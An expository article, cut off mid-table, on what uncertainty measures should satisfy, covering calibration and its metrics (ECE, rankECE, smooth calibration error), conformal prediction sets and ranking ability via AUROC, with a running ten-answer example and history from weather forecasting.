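# What a good uncertainty measure should be required to satisfy

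## What an uncertainty measure is and why it is hard to check

An uncertainty measure is a rule that assigns a number to each of a system's predictions. A higher number means people should rely on the prediction less. The system may be a weather model that forecasts rain, a classifier that sorts medical scans, or a language model that answers questions. Meteorologists have attached such numbers to forecasts since the early twentieth century. In machine learning, the subject is called uncertainty quantification. It matters there because a neural network returns an answer for almost any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data.

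Confidence is the opposite of uncertainty, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the probability that the answer is right. Usage varies. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, sets no upper limit on confidence and uses the 0-to-1 scale only for probabilities.

An uncertainty measure assigns a number to each prediction. A classifier's overall accuracy of 90% doesn't identify which 10% of cases it gets wrong. An uncertainty measure is supposed to help identify those cases, but people disagree about what else it should do.

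### The forms it takes

The most familiar form of uncertainty measure is a probability. A classifier usually gives one probability to each possible class, and the probabilities sum to one. The simplest way to reduce them to a single number is to subtract the highest probability from one, which is often called the maximum-confidence baseline. Another common measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable.

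These two rules can disagree about which of two predictions is more uncertain. Suppose a classifier gives cat, dog and fox the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one photograph, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for another. The second photograph is more uncertain under the maximum-confidence baseline (0.4 against 0.3). The first is more uncertain under entropy (about 1.16 bits against 0.97), because some probability remains on all three animals. Which rule is preferable depends on whether someone only cares if the top answer is correct, which favors the baseline, or wants to know how widely the probability is spread, which favors entropy.

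Other measures are scores with no upper limit, such as the standard deviation of a predicted temperature or the distance between a new input and the nearest training examples. People can compare a distance of 3.7 with other distances from the same system, but they cannot compare it with an observed frequency until they convert it into a probability.

A system can also answer with a set, such as an interval of temperatures or a short list of diagnoses. A larger set indicates more uncertainty, and the sets are meant to contain the true answer at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. Valdenegro-Toro points out that anyone can reach 100% with an interval from minus infinity to infinity, which gives the user no information.

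The last form is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of the probabilities. A sensible forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin that has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses and for a coin that nobody has tossed. A second-order distribution would be narrow around 0.5 for the tossed coin and wide for the untossed one, so it separates chance in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty) from ignorance of the probabilities (epistemic uncertainty).

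There are many ways to produce these numbers. The one that takes the least computation is to use the probabilities that a trained classifier already gives. Ensemble methods train several networks on the same task and use their disagreement. Bayesian neural networks get a similar spread by placing a probability distribution over the network's weights and averaging the predictions over it. Conformal methods take a finished model, measure how badly the true answers fit its predictions on fresh labelled cases, and use those misfits to decide how large the answer sets have to be. One can also prompt a language model to state its confidence, or sample several of its answers to the same question and see how far they agree.

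*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of methods for measuring uncertainty in language models and the kind of test used for each. All the Bayesian methods listed are tested for calibration (agreement between stated confidence and the share of right answers). Most of the methods based on agreement between sampled answers are tested only on ranking, meaning how reliably the measure gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. A Bayesian method and an agreement-based method may therefore both count as successful without having been given the same test.

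### Nobody observes the right number

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, and it rains. That doesn't show that 70% was correct, because rain is also compatible with a forecast of 40% or 95%. That Tuesday happens only once, and it either rains or doesn't. The position paper *Position* (2026) raises the same difficulty for a language model that reports 80% confidence. We can't compare the 80% with the uncertainty the model should have expressed, because no one can observe that uncertainty.

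The usual approach is to pool cases, for example by collecting all the days with a 70% forecast and counting how many were wet. A forecaster can fail this test, but it only checks the forecasts as a group. If half of those days "really" had a 50% chance of rain and the other half 90%, about 70% of them would still be wet, and the forecaster would pass despite giving the wrong probability every day. Dividing the days into smaller groups might expose this, but somebody has to choose the groups, and if each group contains only one day, there is again only one outcome to check each forecast against.

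So evaluators compare the number with something else that they can observe, and hope it is a fair stand-in. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, sorts the stand-ins into four targets:

- correctness: does the uncertainty track whether the answer is right?
- grounding: does it track whether the answer really depends on the documents supplied with the question?
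- underspecification: does it track whether the question leaves out something needed to answer it?
- faithfulness: do the model's different signals of uncertainty, such as its stated confidence and the agreement among its sampled answers, match each other?

Correctness is the default target in the literature, but it can conflict with the others. Suppose a user asks who won the final without naming the sport or the year. If the target is underspecification, uncertainty should be high. But if the model guesses which final the user had in mind and answers correctly, the same high uncertainty counts against the measure under correctness. *probly* (2026), a software library for this kind of work, therefore offers no overall grade for uncertainty and lets the choice of metric depend on the use.

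Even the outcome is sometimes in doubt. According to the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, evaluators mostly ignore errors in rain gauges, which does little harm as long as those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecast. Free-text answers are a harder case because a question can have many acceptable answers, and a judge, often another model, has to decide which ones count. In medicine, evaluators often take the majority opinion of several doctors as the true label. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), when the doctors disagree enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If radiologists split evenly on a scan, a confidence of 0.5 seems to describe the situation well, but evaluators will still score it against a single label.

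The one exception is when evaluators build the test cases themselves. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) generates short memos about invented cases in peer review, covert transfers and credit risk, using a process whose probabilities its designers fixed in advance. Evaluators can then compare a model's reported probability for each memo with the exact one. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) does something similar with 13 partly artificial datasets. The *ProbabilityBench* memos are less realistic because they come from fixed templates, and good behaviour on them is only indirect evidence about real questions.

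Even when every probability in a constructed world is known, more than one quantity could be called the right uncertainty, so we still have to decide what the number is for. The second of these papers had to define true uncertainty before measuring anything. It used posterior risk, roughly the loss to expect from a prediction given what the data leave open, and then examined which notion of true uncertainty the existing methods come closest to. It compares only the order of the estimates with the order of the true values, partly because many uses need only a reliable order. Someone who needs the actual probabilities would want a stricter comparison on the same data.

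### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Weather forecasters faced these problems long before machine learning researchers did. By 1890 some writers on forecasting were already separating a forecast's accuracy from its practical value. In 1968 Winkler and the meteorologist Allan Murphy proposed two standards for people who assess probabilities, one normative and one substantive. Both distinctions partly anticipated Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993), which separated three properties that people had all called "good". Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happens. Value is the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

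A forecaster who thinks rain has a 40% chance but announces 70%, to be on the safe side, is inconsistent whether or not it rains. Only the forecaster knows about the 40%, so, as *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) notes in its account of Murphy's scheme, nobody else can assess consistency directly. Murphy also called leaving the uncertainty out of a forecast altogether "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*.

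It is unclear what consistency would mean for a machine, which may have nothing that corresponds to a private judgment. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the faithfulness target, which compares a model's stated confidence with how much its sampled answers vary. Two signals can agree perfectly even when both are very inaccurate.

Quality is the part that evaluators can check, at least over many forecasts, and most machine-learning metrics measure it. Murphy listed nine aspects of quality, which the Joint Working Group sets out. One is reliability, which machine-learning researchers call calibration. Another is discrimination, the tendency to give an event higher probabilities on the occasions when it occurs. A third is sharpness, the tendency to forecast extreme values. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a very sharp forecaster can still be badly wrong.

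A forecast's quality does not determine its value. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. It also imagines a computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots. That forecast would do very poorly on most standard scores, but a human forecaster who has to write a public warning might find it very useful.

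The value of a forecast also depends on who uses it. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes a case where the same feature of a set of probability forecasts helped users who act at a 30% chance or more and hurt users who act at slightly less than 30%. According to Murphy's history of early forecast evaluation, *The Finley Affair* (1996), a writer named Nichols argued in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction.

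Murphy reported in 1993 that better quality does not always bring extra value. The relation between the two is nonlinear, and if an evaluator measures quality too narrowly, the score can rise while the value falls.

### Requirements, metrics, and requirements on metrics

Arguments about uncertainty measures often confuse three things. A *requirement on the measure* is a condition that its values should meet, for example that 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 should be right. A *metric* is a formula that scores how closely a measure meets the requirement. A *requirement on the metric* is a condition that the formula itself should meet, for example that nobody can improve their score by misreporting what they believe.

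The oldest well-documented case of the confusion involved yes-or-no forecasts rather than probabilities. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

It is reasonable to require that forecasts help people tell dangerous occasions from safe ones, and Finley's did so to some degree. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts, but fewer than 1% of his forecasts of no tornado. The metric was at fault because it gave a better score to a forecast that contained no information.

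Gilbert proposed a replacement that subtracts the hits expected by luck. With 100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornadoes, luck alone would produce 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Finley had 28 hits, out of 123 occasions on which a tornado was forecast, observed or both, so his score is (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8), or about 0.216. Other formulas give different scores for the same table of results. The philosopher C. S. Peirce's formula, the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he gave a false alarm, gives 0.523. A formula from the mathematician M. H. Doolittle gives 0.142.

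Gilbert also tested his own formula, which was less common then and still is. He worked out when it would reach one, when it would fall to zero, and how it would change with more hits or more tornadoes. Murphy calls this kind of check "metaverification". Doolittle's formula passed Gilbert's tests, yet it gives a perfect score to a forecaster who is wrong every time. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose of the score, because forecasts that are always wrong harm people who follow them but are very useful to anyone who knows to do the opposite.

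A lower calibration error shows that an uncertainty measure has improved only if the metric tracks calibration properly and the intended use requires calibration. Current papers often give no argument for the second condition. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) attributes the inconsistent ways in which papers test their methods to unclear requirements.

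### Ten answers and three measures

The disagreement is easier to see in a small invented example. Murphy and Epstein (1967) also used one, in which different ways of scoring forecasts seemed to contradict each other. In this one, a system has answered ten questions, six correctly, and three measures each give every answer a confidence.

| Answer | Outcome | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
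| 1 | right | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 5 | right | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.4 |

The answers are the same in every column, so accuracy is the same and only the confidence differs. Ten answers would be far too few to judge a real measure, so each row is better read as a thousand answers of the same kind. The uncertainty for each answer is one minus the confidence.

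Suppose three measures score the same ten answers, six of which are right. Measure A gives every answer 0.6. Measure B gives 0.99 to the right answers and 0.90 to the wrong ones. Measure C gives 0.8 to five answers, of which four are right, and 0.4 to the other five, of which two are right. Someone who has to estimate how many errors the next batch will contain may well choose a different measure from someone who has time to recheck only four answers.

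## Calibration: stated confidence should match observed frequency

Adding up the uncertainties of the answers in the next batch gives an estimate of how many errors it will contain. In the ten-answer example, which has four errors, measure A gives 10 × 0.4, or 4, and measure C also gives 4. Measure B gives 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.10, or 0.46, so its user would expect one error at most. A and C get the total right because they are calibrated. For example, 80% of the answers to which C gives a confidence of 0.8 are right, and the other confidence values that A and C use also match the share of right answers.

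Human forecasters differ widely in calibration. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) cites research that found experienced weather forecasters to be generally well calibrated. Political and economic commentators did much worse in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011). The optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that occurred about 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that occurred about 12% of the time.

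### The definition and its stronger forms

Write p(x) for the confidence that a system attaches to its answer on input x, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system is perfectly calibrated if

E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that it uses,

where the left side is the average of y over all cases with confidence v. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe an equivalent condition. Take every case and replace its real outcome with the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p(x). The system is perfectly calibrated exactly when someone who sees only the confidences and the outcomes could never tell the real record from the simulated one.

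For a classifier with several classes, this definition covers only the top answer. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 on half its inputs and "dog" with confidence 0.7 on the other half, and that 90% of its "cat" answers and 50% of its "dog" answers are right. Overall, 70% are right, so the classifier meets the definition, even though its confidence in "dog" is 20 points too high. A stricter requirement applies the definition to each class separately. The strictest requirement covers the whole list of probabilities: of all the photographs that get 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, 70% must show cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes. With hundreds of classes, the same list almost never occurs twice, so evaluators can rarely check this directly.

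A measure can also be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated on a particular group of questions. Suppose the first five of the ten questions were about history and the other five about chemistry. That would mean the system got every history question right but only one chemistry question, yet measure A gives a confidence of 0.6 in both subjects. Measure C is also miscalibrated within each subject, because the four history answers it gave 0.8 were all right and the one chemistry answer it gave 0.8 was wrong.

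Multicalibration requires a system to be calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups, such as patients with a given medical history. Gopalan and Hu explain that if the collection is rich enough, a multicalibrated predictor also does well on many loss functions at once, which ordinary calibration doesn't ensure. Somebody still has to choose the subgroups, and the available data and computing power limit how many there can be.

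### Expected calibration error

Real systems are never perfectly calibrated, so evaluators measure the size of the miss. The most popular metric is the expected calibration error:

ECE = E |E[y | p(x)] − p(x)|.

For n answers sorted into groups by confidence, this becomes

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where n_g is the number of answers in group g. In the running example it's natural to group answers by their exact stated value. Measure A has one group, with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Measure C has two groups that both match, so its ECE is also 0. For measure B the sum is 0.6 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.90| = 0.006 + 0.36 = 0.366.

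Nearly all of B's error comes from the 0.90 confidence it assigns to four wrong answers. B is the only one of the three that separates every right answer from every wrong one, but ECE does not measure this separation.

### Why a calibrated number is useful to strangers

The best argument for requiring calibration is that users can act on a calibrated number as if it were the true probability, without knowing anything about the system that produced it. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. Gopalan and Hu show that the same rule is the best available to someone who has only a calibrated forecast, even if the forecast differs from the true probability every day.

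The theorem holds for any set of actions and any payoffs, so a forecaster can publish one number for farmers, pilots and people planning parties without knowing their stakes. Conversely, if taking the forecasts at face value is the best policy for every possible decision, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

Approximate calibration gives an approximate version of the guarantee. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, someone who trusts the forecast does worse than the best possible use of it by at most twice its ECE, on average. For measure B that limit is 0.732, which guarantees very little. A user who trusts B and acts on any answer given at least 80% confidence would act on all ten answers, including the four wrong ones.

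The blogger Jessica stresses in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty* (2024) that the argument covers only people who decide using the number alone. Someone who can also look at the sky may do better. Jessica adds that a calibrated probability doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on, and that no observed outcome can serve as the ground truth for that.

### Calibration and rational belief

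Some philosophers have also tried to use calibration to explain why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The usual explanation is that someone who breaks those laws will regard as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, looked for an argument based on frequencies instead.

Van Fraassen compares judging probabilities to deciding to go to a play. That decision may be reasonable given the reviews, but only a good performance vindicates it. For probability judgments, he takes vindication to be calibration. A set of judgments is then unreasonable if it could not come close to calibration whatever happened, and he proves that this is so exactly when the judgments break the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives today a 1/5 chance of precipitation and a 1/3 chance of snow. Snow is precipitation, so snowy days can't outnumber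 days with precipitation, and no record of similar days could match both numbers.

This requirement is weak, and van Fraassen offers it only as a minimum. A person who is nearly certain every day that it will rain in the Sahara obeys the laws of probability, and would be calibrated in a wet enough world. The argument also needs the premise that calibration is worth aiming at. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, a short account of Caie's criticism of the argument, expresses this premise as the thought that calibration is a "good-making feature" of someone's beliefs.

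Dawid modelled a rational weather forecaster as a coherent Bayesian, someone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who updates them as each day's weather comes in. He proved that such a forecaster must give probability one to being calibrated in the long run. The forecaster must also give probability one to being calibrated on any endless selection of days, such as all the days that follow a wet one, as long as the choice of each day uses only what the forecaster knew the day before.

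Dawid thought this result seriously damaged the theory of coherence. If 80% of daily temperatures turn out higher than the forecaster's median, the value they were given an even chance of exceeding, an onlooker would conclude that the forecasts run low. A coherent forecaster has to regard the record as a fluke. Adjusting future forecasts, for example by saying 20% wherever one would otherwise say 30%, is sensible but incoherent, because the 30% already takes the past record into account.

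The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, accepted the theorem but not the conclusion drawn from it. He argued that nobody could write down the complete set of beliefs the theorem assumes, which would have to cover every future discovery in meteorology, and that no finite run of bad forecasts determines what happens in the long run.

Dawid considered the dilemma harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use it tentatively and change or discard it when its predictions don't match reality. But the dilemma also implies that a Bayesian method's expectation of being calibrated is not evidence that it is calibrated.

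### Calibrated forecasts that nobody would want

Measure A is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to pick out a wrong answer. Any forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by always announcing the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day.

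In 2007, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Under this rule, the best forecast is the calibrated one whose probabilities are closest to 0 and 1. In the running example, C is better than A because it separates a group at 0.8 from a group at 0.4. B is sharper than both but is excluded because it isn't calibrated.

Taken literally, this principle can rank a less informative forecaster above a more informative one. Foster and Hart mention a forecaster who gives a 75% chance of rain on every wet day and 25% on every dry day. These forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, but they are miscalibrated. If half the days are wet, the principle therefore ranks this forecaster below one who says 50% every day.

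But this sort of miscalibration is easy to repair. A forecaster can replace each forecast of 75% with the frequency of rain on earlier days when the forecast was 75%, and do the same for 25%. Foster and Hart prove that making this correction day by day removes, in the long run, all of the mean squared error due to miscalibration, whatever the weather does. The same repair would turn B's 0.99 into 1 and its 0.90 into 0. It can't help the forecaster who always says 50%, because that forecast doesn't separate wet days from dry ones. Calibration is perhaps best checked last, after finding out whether a measure distinguishes between cases at all.

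The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 that calibration, used alone as a score, can reward misreporting. Suppose a forecaster has given an 80% chance of rain on each of nine days, and it rained on all nine. For the tenth day, the forecaster believes the chance is 10%. Reporting 10% gives an expected ECE of about 0.20 over the ten days, mostly because the first nine were wetter than forecast. Reporting 80% again lowers the expected ECE to 0.11, a better score, because a dry day would bring the frequency of rain in the 80% group down to 90%.

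One defence is to test calibration on other selections of days. Dawid notes that a forecaster who cheats is not guaranteed to pass these tests. Another defence is to use a scoring rule under which forecasters always get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The problem is also milder for a fixed model tested on a very large fresh sample. True probabilities have an ECE of zero there, so no false report can score better, although always reporting the base rate scores equally well.

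### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing nothing about the weather, not even the base rate. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who may randomise can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who wants the forecaster to fail. The forecaster has to randomise because the opponent could use a fixed rule to work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

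Foster and Vohra's 2011 proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The forecaster may announce only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, and incurs a penalty equal to the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies. If the opponent must first reveal a strategy, which may involve chance, the forecaster can compute the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over enough days, the expected penalty is then at most 1/k. By the minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, the forecaster can do equally well without seeing the opponent's strategy. So some randomised rule keeps the expected penalty at or below 1/k whatever the weather, and a large enough k makes this bound as small as one likes.

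Other tests have the same weakness. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni showing that if a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and very probably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can very probably pass it too.

One way around this is to compare two forecasters. If one of them knows the truth, a test can identify which one. Another way relies on limits on computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which many cryptographic schemes assume is infeasible.

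Foster and Hart conclude that calibration is a poor test of expertise but still a useful property for forecasts to have. That seems right, because the guarantee about umbrellas depends only on the match between forecasts and frequencies, however the forecaster achieved it. For machine learning, the theorem adds little to the problem measure A already poses, since a constant forecast can be calibrated on a fixed population without any game theory.

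### Why calibration error is hard to measure

In the running example, thousands of answers share each confidence value. A real classifier might give 0.8731 to one input and 0.8729 to the next, and may never repeat a value. If evaluators grouped answers by exact value, each group would hold one answer with an accuracy of 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated system would look badly calibrated. So they sort the answers into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy.

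ECE depends on the choice of bins. A fourth measure, D, gives 0.52 to the six right answers and 0.72 to the four wrong ones. Grouped by stated value, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.576. If two equal bins split the scale from 0 to 1, all ten answers fall into the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the binned ECE is 0. With three equal bins, the two values fall into different bins and the binned ECE is 0.576 again.

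Wide bins can hide errors in this way, and narrow bins make errors appear where there are none, because accuracy in a bin with few answers fluctuates by chance. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates this effect for the squared version of ECE, which averages the squares of the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated system whose predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average estimate with K bins and n predictions is close to K/(6n). With 50 bins and 1,000 predictions, that is about 0.0083. The square root is about 0.09, so the system's confidence typically appears to be off by nine percentage points even though it is perfectly calibrated.

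A better estimator can't remove the difficulty altogether. Suppose a system gives many slightly different confidences, all near 0.5, in each of two hypothetical worlds. In the first, every answer has an even chance of being right, so the system is almost perfectly calibrated and its squared ECE is about 0. In the second, answers are always right at some exact confidence values and always wrong at others, with the two kinds of value so finely interleaved that no one could see a pattern. The squared ECE is then about 0.25. A sample that never contains the same confidence value twice looks the same in both worlds, so any estimator must be off by about 0.125 in at least one of them. Chatterjee and Barber state the general result that the unavoidable error is c(1 − c)/2 for a system whose confidences fill some interval around c. This error doesn't depend on sample size, so more data doesn't help.

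Evaluators therefore have to assume something about how accuracy varies with confidence. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) show that assuming bounded variation is enough. This assumption limits how far the curve of accuracy against confidence moves up and down in total. With it and specially constructed bins, they obtain an upper bound on the calibration error that holds with high probability. They focus on upper bounds because people usually want to certify that the error is small. The interleaved world breaks the assumption, but it's hard to think of a real classifier that would behave like that.

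### rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber do away with fixed bins. They sort the predictions by confidence and compare each with its neighbor:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i)(y_{i+1} − p_{i+1}),

where the sum runs over the n − 1 neighboring pairs in the sorted list. If the system is calibrated, the differences y − p scatter around zero independently and their products average out to zero. If the system is overconfident by 0.2 in some region, both members of a pair there have an average difference of −0.2, and the product averages 0.04. That is the squared gap, which is what squared ECE is meant to capture.

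Measure B's squared ECE is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.90², or about 0.324. Its rankECE is also about 0.324 if each row of the example stands for a thousand answers, with tiny differences in confidence to break the ties. On the ten answers alone, rankECE is 0.242, because only three of the nine neighboring pairs consist of two wrong answers.

On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared ECE, and with at least four predictions its average is zero only if the system is perfectly calibrated. Binned ECE lacks the second property, as measure D showed. On average, rankECE falls below the squared ECE by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of the gap between accuracy and confidence. This bound is consistent with the impossibility result because V is very large in the interleaved world, where rankECE would be near zero while the squared ECE is 0.25.

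In simulations with known probabilities, Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE with four ways of choosing the number of bins. rankECE approached the true squared ECE quickly, even when accuracy oscillated rapidly with confidence. Using ten bins missed much of the error in those cases, and using one bin for every 20 predictions gave estimates that stayed too high however large the sample.

A second experiment tested four existing sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, with samples of 100 to 10,000 predictions. rankECE was again closer to the reference value, while the ten-bin estimate worked for two of the classifiers and was inconsistent for the other two. This is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true ECE of those classifiers, and the reference was a binned estimate, corrected for bias and computed from 50,000 reviews. rankECE also needs predictions that can be put in a single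 order, so how to extend it to several outcomes at once is an open question.

### What to require of a calibration metric

rankECE is an attempt to approximate ECE, but it is not obvious that ECE is the right target. Gopalan and Hu list four things one might want from a measure of approximate calibration:

- it should keep the benefits of perfect calibration, such as simple decisions, in approximate form
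- evaluators should be able to estimate it efficiently from a sample
- a tiny change in the predictions should not change it much
- it should extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes

In their assessment ECE has only the first of these properties, and no known measure has all four.

A two-input example shows that ECE is discontinuous. One input has outcome 0 and the other has outcome 1, so a predictor that says 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions change to 0.499 and 0.501, respectively, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. Binning doesn't fix this, because the result then depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both predictions in the middle bin and gives 0, while an even number separates them and gives 0.499.

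Distance from calibration is a continuous alternative. It is the average amount by which the predictions would have to change to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In the two-input example it is at most 0.001. For measure B it is 0.354, because B's average confidence has to fall from 0.954 to 0.6. Smooth calibration error is closely related to this distance. ECE is the largest value of E[w(p)(y − p)] over all weighting functions w with values between −1 and 1, and smooth calibration error is the largest value over only those w that change gradually with p. Smooth calibration error has every property on the list except the last.

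A continuous metric can understate miscalibration that affects decisions, as measure D shows. Moving all of D's confidences to 0.6 would make it perfectly calibrated, and the average change is only 0.096, so D is nearly calibrated by this standard. But someone who acts only on answers with confidence of at least 0.7 would act on D's four wrong answers and none of the right ones. D's ECE of 0.576 is high enough to reflect this problem. Which metric is better depends on whether small differences in confidence will trigger different actions.

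A calibration measure should also be truthful, meaning that forecasters can't improve their scores by misreporting their beliefs. ECE fails this requirement on small samples, as the example of the forecaster with nine wet days showed.

### The same requirement for sets of answers

When a system answers with a set, the counterpart of calibration is set coverage. Dawid applied the idea to temperature intervals. A forecaster's 75% intervals are calibrated if, in the long run, 75% of them contain the actual temperature. Split conformal prediction can achieve such coverage with almost any model. The following steps produce sets that contain the true answer 90% of the time.

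1. Train the model on part of the labelled data and hold back n other cases.
2. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits an input, such as one minus the probability that the model gives to that answer.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each held-back case, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take as the threshold the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

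With 99 held-back cases, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox gets the set {cat, dog}, and one with 0.98 for cat gets {cat}.

The method works because the score of the true answer for the new input is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% probability of falling in the first 90. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the held-back cases were equally likely to come in any order. The guarantee holds even if the model's own probabilities are badly miscalibrated. If the new inputs come from a different hospital or year, exchangeability may fail, and the guarantee may no longer hold.

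Coverage alone is as easy to satisfy as calibration alone. A method that returns every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage. So people also require the sets to be small, just as they require probabilities to be sharp. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee anything about the size of the sets, which depends on the model and on the score chosen in step 2.

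The 90% is also only an average. If the sets cover 95% of cases among common patients, who make up nine tenths of the total, and 45% among the rest, overall coverage is 90%. A doctor would rather have 90% coverage for the particular patient being treated. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that when inputs practically never repeat, a method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must return intervals of infinite average length for a quantity such as temperature. The reason is similar to the one for ECE. No finite sample can rule out that outcomes vary wildly in a tiny region around the new input, so an interval that allows for every possibility has to include almost every value.

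As with multicalibration, a practical compromise is to name some groups in advance and carry out steps 3 to 5 separately for each. Each group then gets its own 90% coverage guarantee, provided it has enough held-back cases. With only eight, the required position is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the only set that guarantees 90% coverage is the one that contains every answer.

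## Ranking ability, and why it is not the same as calibration

Someone who has time to recheck only four of the ten answers should choose measure B, because its four least confident answers are the four wrong ones. Measure C gives a confidence of 0.4 to five answers, three of them wrong, so rechecking four of those five at random catches 2.4 errors on average. Measure A gives every answer the same confidence, so the four to recheck have to be picked at random from all ten, which catches 1.6 errors on average. Yet A and C are calibrated, while B has an ECE of 0.366.

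B has ranking ability, meaning that its uncertainty is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Many machine-learning papers call this discrimination, as meteorologists do.

### Counting pairs

The usual metric for ranking ability is AUROC. Pick a wrong answer and a right answer at random, and let u stand for uncertainty. Then

AUROC = P(u_wrong > u_right) + ½ P(u_wrong = u_right).

A perfect ranking scores 1, random numbers score about 0.5, and a ranking that is exactly backwards scores 0.

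The running example has four wrong answers and six right ones, which makes 24 pairs. Under A, all 24 pairs are ties, which count as half each, so AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5. Under B, the wrong answer is more uncertain in all 24 pairs, so AUROC is 1. Under C, the three wrong answers at 0.4 are more uncertain than the four right answers at 0.8, which accounts for 12 pairs. Another ten pairs are ties, six at 0.4 and four at 0.8. In the last two pairs, the wrong answer at 0.8 is less uncertain than a right answer at 0.4. C's AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 17/24.

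| Measure | Wrong answer more uncertain | Ties | Right answer more uncertain | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.366 |
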